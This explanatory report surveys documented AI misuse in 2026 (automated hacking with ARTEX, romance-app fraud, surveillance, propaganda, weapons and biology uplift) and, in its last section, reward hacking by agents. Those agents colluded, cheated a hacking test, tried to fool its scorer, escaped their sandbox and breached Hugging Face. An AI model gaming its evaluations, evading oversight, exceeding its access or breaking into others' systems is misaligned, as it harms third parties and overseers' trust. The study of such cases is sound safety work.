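Parts of the account have outside support. Microsoft described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic did. Martin writes that security experts have largely applauded the September report, and that it contains technical traces of the attacks, which other companies can look for in their own systems. OpenAI's comparable reports contain fewer of these traces. But he points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for misuse. The company chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones,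 so they don't show how common such attacks are.

It is also hard to say how much AI helped the attackers. Anthropic looks at whether AI made an operation faster, larger or deeper, but it can't observe how the same attackers would have done without it. The case that AI made a real difference is strong where one activist handled dozens of targets, because one person's time is limited. It is weaker for the Russian group, which Anthropic thinks belongs to a state with plenty of trained hackers.

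Anthropic says that only one of the cases involved Fable or its Mythos-class models, its most capable. In that case, a rival laboratory tried to copy a model's abilities. The Mythos models were not open to the general public, so most criminals had no chance to misuse them, and the lack of other cases is only weak evidence that the safeguards on Fable and the Mythos models work.

The most important limit is that Anthropic sees only people who use Claude. An attacker whose account it closes can move to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The next cases show how easy that has become.

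### ARTEX

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report what they find. ARTEX is a program that automates this job. A developer using the name Autumn-27 put it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, for anyone to download. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), the user names a target and an objective in ordinary language, and ARTEX splits the objective into tasks for specialised AI agents. The agents choose their next steps based on what they have found so far, and a person can watch and intervene. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or another model.

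On 13 November the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and the tool lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as a supplier portal that nobody has looked at in years. The FBI found that attackers mostly ran it on Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap, and the FBI saw no sign that they refuse when the user presents the attack as a test.

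The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but others had already copied it. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports that altered versions and a commercial edition still circulate. Shivam adds that the security firm Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX control panel, of which 1,608 were openly reachable in early November. Some of these systems may belong to honest testers. Check Point also got into the databases of ten carelessly configured installations, and its investigation found several groups using ARTEX for profit.

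The best-known victims are three South Korean banks, which iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) names as Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. The attacker used ARTEX with agents running on Anthropic's Claude Code and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a 26-year-old in China who was after money, according to Phillips's *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (2026). CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker is a Chinese speaker with a financial motive. It bases this on ARTEX's Chinese origin and the Chinese-language instructions given to the agents.

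The first of these reasons is weak because anyone could download ARTEX. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspected members of a local gang who had mostly used the same tool. They are accused of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records. The language of the instructions is better evidence, although an attacker could fake it to mislead investigators.

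Attackers also used ARTEX in an October attack on customers of ConnectWise, which sells a cloud backup service. Press reports differ on its scale. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the attack enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. But Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that it involved "attempted authentication" against that many, which means only that someone tried to log in. The security firm Huntress has identified at least 162 organisations that the attackers got into, or about 7%.

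Reports about Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that CrowdStrike tracks, are similarly confused. iAfrica reports that the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both outlets credit CrowdStrike. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because "at least nine" is a minimum, but anyone quoting either as the number of victims needs to say what it counts.

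The FBI was more careful about attribution than some of the coverage. Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công* (2026) notes that the bureau did not say which group or government was behind the attacks. Companies made the attributions. CrowdStrike did so in the Vapor Panda case, and Microsoft blames a group aligned with China in the ConnectWise case.

Amazon runs decoy computers to attract attackers, and The Vanguard USA reports that these decoys recorded the activity of ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. In the largest campaign, the attackers stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI models, then used them to run the agents that looked for more keys. Anthropic also found attackers using stolen keys. The activist in its September report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three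 weeks. When attackers use a stolen key, the victim is billed for the AI use, and the developer, which watches for suspicious accounts, sees the activity under a legitimate customer's account.

### The same methods, but more of them

On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about ARTEX and several similar tools. CISA has responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). In one way this is better evidence than an AI developer's report, because CISA dealt with the incidents itself and has no AI model to sell. But MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, points out that CISA didn't say how many incidents there were or name any of the federal agencies affected. The alert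 therefore shows that such attacks happen in the United States, but not how much damage they have done.

CISA also found that the tools let attackers work faster and on more targets, but don't change how they work or which weaknesses they look for. Anthropic came to the same view of its own cases, in which people relied on stolen passwords, out-of-date software and deceptive emails, as hackers have for decades.

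Although the methods were old, some of the flaws involved were new. The French-speaking activist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and developed the attack with Claude's help. The group in Hunan found several unknown flaws in a major security product. Looking for new flaws is also an old method, but skilled people used to do it slowly. The growing number of discoveries is becoming a problem for the people who have to repair the software.

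Because the tools use familiar methods, they are less dangerous to organisations that already have basic defences. A login that also requires a physical key will stop an attack that depends on a stolen password, whether a person or an AI agent is carrying it out. CISA recommends standard measures: putting fewer systems on the internet, installing updates, using logins that resist phishing, and dividing networks to limit an intruder's movement. The Swiss cybersecurity agency also recommends regular penetration tests, and the Irish one recommends decoys. Decoys should work well for now, because the agents sacrifice stealth for speed and tend to interact with everything they find.

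The finding is much less comforting for everyone else. Suppose a skilled hacker studies ten companies a month by hand and breaks into two. With agents, he tries five hundred less carefully and breaks into 25. His success rate has dropped from 20% to 5%, but he has far more victims. These numbers are invented, but the ConnectWise attack looks much like this. It involved thousands of attempts and had a low success rate, but still compromised at least 162 organisations.

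Some organisations also lose the protection of not being worth a skilled attacker's time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues, in Help Net Security's article, that skilled attackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets. A small firm with unusual in-house software could expect only crude automated scans. It is now practical for an AI agent to study that software closely, along with the firm's forgotten web pages. Roth recommends removing every feature and connection that people don't need.

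Faster attacks make matters worse, because defenders who rely on noticing an intruder also need time to respond. As Roth says, an alarm can arrive within seconds, but deciding to switch off a system the business depends on can take an hour. MeriTalk cites research by the company Elastic in which attackers used stolen passwords an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

AI has not made every gang as capable as a government. In GovCIO Media's *FBI Scales Defensive AI to Strengthen Cybersecurity Operations*, FBI official Leatherman says that AI gives middling attackers "nation-state-type capabilities". That is true of the number of targets they can handle but less true of stealth, since spies often want to stay in a network unnoticed for months and the current tools are easy to detect. Anthropic thinks that AI has lowered the cost of attacks while leaving the possible gains largely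 unchanged. If so, there should be many more incidents of a familiar size. The main exception is an attack on a supplier, where a single break-in can expose hundreds of customers.

### Attacks on water and energy systems

So far the damage in these cases has been to data and money. Attacks on industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves, could cause physical damage. They are also a good test of how carefully people attribute attacks, which requires establishing both who did it and whether AI made any difference.

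TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports on a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and other US agencies about attacks on Siemens controllers in the energy, water and farming industries. The agencies say that the attackers used AI to develop their malware, and that this greatly reduced the expertise and time they needed. They have not said who the attackers are. They list damaged equipment and accidents among the possible consequences, not as events that have already happened.

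An attack in July 2026 targeted the industrial equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota. There are indications of Iranian involvement, but TechRadar mentions no use of AI. The case above did involve AI, but its attacker is unknown, so the evidence from the two cases doesn't support the claim that Iran has used AI to attack American water systems.

To prove that AI played a part, investigators need evidence such as a model developer's records, or instructions that the attacker wrote for an AI agent and left on a server. Speed or tidy code isn't enough, because competent people also write tidy code. Many of the controllers were reachable from the internet and poorly protected, so an attacker might not have needed AI. Even if AI did write the malware, the attacker might have managed without it.

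### Fraud

The FBI counted fraud involving AI separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives losses of $893 million from more than 22,000 complaints, or about $40,000 per complaint. Most of the money, $632 million, went to investment scams. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to all investment scams.

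The FBI thinks the real figures could be higher. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, so they have no reason to mention AI. But a complaint that does mention AI doesn't prove that the fraud would have failed without it. The total is close to a billion dollars, but no single fraud in it was a major incident.

Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. About three in four of the profiles were Claude playing a character. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, which helped persuade doubtful users that the other profiles were real too.

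Claude complied in almost every conversation that Anthropic sampled. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single chat revealed the fraud. In a few cases the model's reasoning identified the harm, including where a user had mentioned a serious illness, but it stayed in character. Safeguards that check one conversation at a time are badly suited to detecting a fraud that is visible only across thousands.

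### Surveillance

Governments have used AI to do work with fewer staff. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that collects intelligence on religious groups, work that once took several teams of analysts. With Claude's help, a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month into targets including Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong.

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran that it associates, with high confidence, with paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It used Claude to analyse about 155,000 tweets and pick out 39 accounts belonging to opponents of the government and Iranians abroad. The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to help build a browser extension that looked like a prayer-times tool but secretly collected the identities of social media users.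 Both units fed their results into the same filing system, which recorded a person's beliefs and criminal record and had a tab for "action".

Claude refused when the Iranian units asked openly for profiles or propaganda, but often did not when they asked for software. Such requests are difficult for safeguards to handle because the code for a surveillance database looks much like the code for any other database.

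The case from Mali had the most lasting result. One person, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a system for the state intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. This person removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a report on any phone number. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. Anthropic closed the account, which stopped further development, but the finished system runs on the government's own computers with a different AI model.

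Defining harm as deaths and financial losses would miss all of this, at least until somebody is arrested or killed. Even then, it would be hard to show that a particular report led to a particular arrest.

### Propaganda

Anthropic also describes nine propaganda operations and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on a single platform) to six.

| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Reach |
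|---|---|---|
| A single operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts meant to look like ordinary citizens' opinions | 1 |
| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company, targeting Malaysia | Profiles of voters in 222 constituencies and the control of about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| A single operator in Bangladesh | At least 300 invented news stories and 1,500 headlines | 3 |
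| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans and messages in six languages | 3 |
| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content against France and the opposition | 4 |

The amount of material an operation published had little to do with how many people it reached. The French agency published in about 20 languages but attracted hardly any readers, partly because Anthropic caught the operation early. The operation in the Central African Republic did better because it had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner had set up in 2017. The main obstacle for propagandists has always been getting people to listen, and AI has so far helped much less with that than with writing.

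The usual caution applies to these ratings, because Anthropic can see what people write with Claude but relies on others to learn what happens to it afterwards. The ratings also measure audience size, which is the wrong measure for some operations. One operation that scores only a two on the Breakout Scale was run by supporters of an exiled Iranian opposition group, who had Claude study about 8,400 messages by a real activist and then write to his contacts in his style. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were being deceived. The group kept files on people inside Iran, including their arrest history, and used the conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of them.

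## Can today's AI help people build weapons?

To build a weapon, a person needs information, hands-on skill, materials and a way to test the result. Chatbots mainly supply information, which limits how much they help a beginner, who usually lacks the other three as well. An expert with a laboratory or workshop already has those three and may lack only time or someone to write the software. Evidence about how much AI helps one group is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps the other.

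### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

AISI found that frontier models beat PhD-level experts at answering biology questions, but a beginner may not be able to use those answers in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomised controlled trial, the method doctors use to test new drugs.

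The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76, the control group, had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

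AI made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The control group's lead means very little, because two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, where the models often got sequences and supplies wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense because people learn lab work partly by watching.

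Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimate that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so if their statistical model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies between making success about a quarter less likely and making it 2.6 times as likely. They ran this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

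Given the trial's size, its results make a very large average effect unlikely, such as mid-2025 chatbots making beginners five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but they can't rule out a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The real rates were far lower, so if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. On the main measure, the data are compatible with AI raising the share of beginners who finish from 6.6% to about 17%.

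An average can also hide large gains by a few people. If AI made no difference to most beginners but turned one in a thousand into a competent virologist, a trial with 77 AI users would very likely include none of those people, even though they might pose most of the risk.

The conditions were easier than a real attacker's in some ways and harder in others. The participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. But they worked four hours a day, weren't allowed to study at home and had only eight weeks, while someone planning an attack might spend years on it.

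A more serious problem is that all the models in the trial are now well behind the frontier, including OpenAI's GPT-5, which participants received only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial is good evidence that, in 2025, models with high scores on biology questions did not make beginners competent in a laboratory. Only a trial with the models of late 2026 could show whether that is still true.

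### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 concerns help with producing weapons that already exist, and the worry is mostly about people with limited training who would fail without that help. CB-2 concerns help with creating new weapons. Here the worry is mostly about skilled teams, because a beginner is unlikely to invent a weapon that specialists have not.

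Anthropic guards its stronger models as though they could give the help that CB-1 describes. Its risk report lists the measures, which include filters that check conversations as they happen, access restrictions, and rewards for outsiders who find ways to bypass the filters. These precautions don't establish that a model can enable a novice to make a weapon. The trial suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners only modest help on average.

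In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. But it also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true if a model can save an expert team a lot of work without enabling the team to make a new weapon. Still, Anthropic set the threshold and graded its own models, as OpenAI did with its "Critical" grade.

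Anthropic has also become less confident that its models can't help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. In its September 2026 report, it says tests clearly put its 2025 models well below that level of ability, but it no longer gives that assurance for its current models. It released Fable 5 with filters that block a wide range of biological questions, including some that could serve legitimate research.

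### Five biological cases

Anthropic's September report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withholds the names of the people, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or stronger biological property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Their request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed it to use other companies'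 more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to the weakest ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks these models mostly helped with clerical work on data and study design, and that a stronger model would have helped much more.

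A stronger model did help in the third case. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The project concerned how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The filters let the request through because the project explicitly aimed to weaken a virus.

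The other two researchers worked on toxins, which don't spread from person to person. One built a catalogue of animal venoms and a program for improving the molecules, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports. The filters hardly interfered with either project, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new molecules.

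Anthropic could not tell what these people intended because weapons research and medical research can involve the same experiments. A scientist who learns which changes make a virus dangerous can use the knowledge to recognise a natural outbreak early or to cause an outbreak deliberately. Someone reading the conversation can't tell which is intended unless the user openly states malice, and Anthropic considers such statements a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. The researchers themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Thousands of scientists worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

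Circumstances such as a military institute or a request for vagueness are some evidence of a concealed purpose, but each has innocent explanations. A scientist might describe a toxin vaguely to protect an unpublished result. The researchers who hid their location were getting around a regional ban, which anyone in those countries has to do to use Claude. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

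Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It does not regard the five cases as evidence of an imminent attack. The cases do show that trained biologists find these models useful enough to go to considerable trouble to use them, whereas the trial studied beginners. There was no control group, so it is unknown how much faster or better the biologists' work became.

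### Chemicals, toxins and a plot in India

There is less evidence on chemical weapons. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards developing chemical weapons in some February 2026 tests where they operated a computer through its graphical interface. This is evidence that the models' refusals can fail, but it isn't evidence of uplift. The drug-discovery program of 2022 didn't demonstrate uplift either, because nobody made the molecules it proposed.

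The real case people cite most often comes from India. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that people had consulted AI models about making substances like ricin, a poison from a plant, in what the article calls the "Red Four attack". The name is apparently a mistake for Red Fort, the Delhi monument near which a car bomb exploded in November 2025. But the ricin plot is a separate case, which police in Gujarat state uncovered the same month. According to Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025), officials were still investigating a possible link between the suspects in the two cases.

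In the ricin case, police arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two younger men. Investigators believe the three were working for a handler abroad from Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and that they planned to poison food and water. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* reports that India's National Investigation Agency has since charged all three, and that no court has yet tested the allegations.

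AI seems to have played a small part. The doctor followed detailed instructions from his handler, and used search engines and ChatGPT to look for materials and places to buy them. When he was arrested, he had not managed to isolate the toxin or decided how to deliver it. He could quite possibly have got just as far without ChatGPT.

The sources for AI's role are also weaker than they appear. Indago used its own report-writing software to compile its account from press stories in under two hours, and it advises readers to verify critical details. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) treats the plot as an early example of a would-be poisoner learning from AI, but it takes that detail from Indago, so it isn't independent confirmation.

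Alexe also cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents worldwide since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the people involved produced only crude material. That record is the best reason for scepticism about this kind of attack. Nearly everyone who tried failed to make the poison well enough, and a chatbot that helps with buying supplies doesn't solve that problem.

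Alexe worries that AI makes the early stages of a plot harder to see. Security services have traditionally looked for suspicious purchases, laboratory activity and the movements of trained people. Someone who learns from a chatbot, especially one running on his own computer, gives them less to notice at first. This may well be true in general, but AI did not keep the doctor's plot hidden. According to Indago, the suspects were already under surveillance because of their activity on extremist channels, the doctor had bought equipment and chemicals in large quantities, and investigators found his ChatGPT history.

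### Rockets, drones and other conventional weapons

Conventional weapons, such as guns and explosives, have killed far more people than biological weapons but have received less attention from AI developers.

Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026) reports on the charge sheet for the Red Fort bombing, which killed 11 people. One of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, served as the engineer of a group linked to al-Qaeda. He allegedly used ChatGPT to research how to build an explosive rocket, and tested rockets in a forest. A car bomb caused the deaths, so the allegation about rockets doesn't show that ChatGPT contributed to them. But it describes a person with some technical skill using a chatbot alongside his own experiments, which is how one would expect a useful tool to fit into bomb-making.

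States and militias have used AI more thoroughly. Anthropic's September report describes six cases:

| Who | What they used Claude for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | A test launch, which appears to have failed |
| Probably freelancers, in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Simulations, and code running on real circuit boards |
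| Someone in China, probably linked to an arms manufacturer | A specification and a proposal for a weapon against torpedoes | More than 200 pages of documents and parts of the software |
| A military researcher in China | Software for jamming radar and planning attacks on air defences | Twelve versions, with simulated targets in Taiwan |
| A procurement manager in Moscow | Getting round European export controls | Tender documents and enquiries to suppliers |
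| A defence intelligence writer in China | Collecting public information on foreign microwave weapons | Briefings intended for senior officials |

The Yemeni cell had three weapons programmes, including one for a ballistic missile that it hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* considers it clear from the context that it is the Iran-backed Houthi militia. The members used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but others got through because the members hid what the software was for and split the work into small pieces.

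The cell launched a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever produced a working weapon. Software that runs well in a simulation may still fail in a real flight. But weapons engineers expect some tests to fail, and their progress depends on how quickly they find the cause. If AI helps them find it sooner, a programme can improve faster even when the AI's first answers are wrong. Closing the accounts may not have stopped the work, because the cell had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

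The Russian drone software is alarming mainly because its design would let a small onboard language model select targets, including people, and trigger an explosion without human approval. The team trained a separate program on footage of combat in Ukraine to tell friend from enemy, and used a location in Donetsk as its example target. The team claimed to have funding from the Russian defence ministry, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team got as far as running code on real hardware, which is well short of flying a swarm in combat, where an opponent would jam signals and shoot at the drones.

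In the cases that involved building weapons, the people already had the expertise and equipment, and AI supplied the labour they lacked. A militia that has rockets but few programmers can use guidance software immediately, whereas a lone extremist with the same software has no rockets to guide. For now, AI may do more for small armies than for untrained individuals, which is nearly the opposite of the common fear that it will give an untrained individual the power of an army.

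AI can also help people obtain materials, which are often the part of a weapons programme that information can't replace, by giving them information about suppliers. In the procurement case, the manager used Claude to find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and to write emails that hid the real buyer's identity. Each request looked like routine office work, so it would be very hard for a filter to catch.

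Anthropic also reports that its models are steadily improving at simulated tasks in weapons development and in locating people from fragments of information. Its researchers began these tests because most real conflict is fought with conventional weapons.

### Why most terrorists keep to guns and bombs

Terrorism scholars have a good objection to much of the alarm, based on what attackers want rather than what AI can do. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington argue that terrorist groups are conservative about technology because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the whole network to the police. Guns and several kinds of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade because they are cheap and effective.

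The ricin suspects fit this pattern. Observer Research Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Terror Plot* reports that police found three pistols and 30 cartridges in the doctor's car. The suspects had these weapons ready to use, but they had not made any ricin.

Most groups also have political reasons to avoid a biological attack. They want supporters and concessions, and an epidemic could kill the people they claim to represent. CSIS therefore expects AI to matter mostly in propaganda, recruitment, fraud and routine planning, and to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. It doubts that AI will produce many highly sophisticated attacks, because it can't supply trust, organisation or steady nerves. Broekaert and Clarke, who study Islamic State's use of technology, likewise argue for assessing the threat soberly, based on how such groups have adopted earlier inventions, though they warn against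 overlooking rare and extreme events.

Past alarms support the sceptics. In 2009, President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and others wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States. Terrorists have since killed many people with knives and vehicles, but investigators have yet to confidently attribute a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. False alarms also divert money from preventing more likely attacks, such as shootings.

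The counterargument is that one unusual attacker would be enough to cause enormous harm. CSIS itself sees a greater danger in cults, nihilists and others who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose. The FBI now has a category for people who commit crimes because they hate society as a whole and want it to collapse. In the expected-harm calculation, such people barely increase the number of people who intend to attack, but they could make the damage from each successful attack enormous.

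Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example, and it offers evidence for both sides. The cult had numerous scientists and engineers and wanted to kill on a large scale, so it is wrong to assume that skilled people never want such weapons. Yet its biological work had only limited success. The disagreement is over whether AI would have solved the problems Aum got stuck on. A group like that would have its own laboratories, money and training, and would need help with particular technical obstacles, which is where Anthropic's biologists seem to have found Claude useful. Neither the trial with beginners nor the record of failed ricin plots tests whether AI would help such a group.

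If AI makes a new method dependable, the preference for reliability that now keeps terrorist groups away from it will instead draw them towards it. CSIS describes terrorists as capable adopters of technology that others have already made cheap. Islamic State used social media better than most governments did, and in 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. The analysts in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) consider the global jihadist movement too fractured to repeat an operation like the September 11 attacks, but think that advanced technology creates equally dangerous threats.

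On present evidence, the sceptics are probably right about most groups in the near term. Their argument is a reason to worry less about novices with viruses, but not about bombs, guns and drones, the weapons terrorists prefer. Breaking Defense (2026) therefore urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones, and to hire people who understand terrorism. Anthropic has recently added filters for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

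## Can misaligned AI systems do damage before they are general?

In the misuse cases described so far, a person had the motive and used an AI system for skill or labour. In 2026, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. The known damage was well short of a major incident, but the agents were not general by most definitions, and nothing suggests that they intended harm. Whether similar behaviour could do more damage depends on why the agents did it and how hard such agents are to stop.

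### How rewards can teach an agent to overstep

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The program often checks only the result, not how the agent got it.

Suppose an agent has to find out what a supplier charges for a part. The price list is behind a login, but one of the supplier's employees once left a password in a public file. The agent gets full marks if it uses this shortcut and reports the right price, so the scoring gives it no reason to respect the login. It can therefore break into the supplier's system without being hostile to the supplier.

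Let h be the chance that honest work earns the mark, s the chance that the shortcut gives the right answer, and c the chance that the scorer catches the shortcut and awards nothing. The shortcut pays better whenever

s × (1 − c) > h

If honest work succeeds 30% of the time and the shortcut 80%, the scorer has to catch more than 62.5% of shortcuts for honest work to score higher on average. If the task is impossible, honest work never succeeds, and the shortcut scores higher even if the scorer catches it 99 times out of 100. The formula leaves out the supplier's loss unless the developer adds a penalty for it.

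Real training is more complicated, because developers also train models to follow rules. But OpenAI's technical report on the July breach describes cases much like this. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post through an interface that had no such function. It gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the breach.

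Developers can't punish every shortcut, because an unexpected shortcut is often what a user wants. For example, an agent saves time if it finds that a colleague has already solved the problem and reuses the solution. Whether that reuse is theft depends on who owns the solution and what the user has permission to do, and a scoring program may have no information about either.

### The breach of Hugging Face

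The test that led to the breach is called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test to measure how well its models could hack. From 7 July 2026 it launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for days. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

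Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) recount in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent concluded its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could never reveal the flag. On the evening of 8 July it left a message where other agents could find it, asking them for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. In the end about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

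Most of them seem to have had the same problem. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The formula above predicts this, since an agent that cannot succeed honestly has nothing to lose by cheating.

The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. One sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts because the results might help the rest, occasionally after other agents pressed them to. They also got in each other's way and pursued several wrong theories.

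Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat that gave them the flag for any task. Submitting the flags would have earned them full marks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

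That effort led them to Hugging Face. By then, agents had left their test environment and could reach the internet. Some targeted Hugging Face because it hosts material from many AI tests and might hold clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed online, and on 11 July agents got into the company's internal systems. About 700 took part. Early the next morning a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

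### What the agents were trying to do

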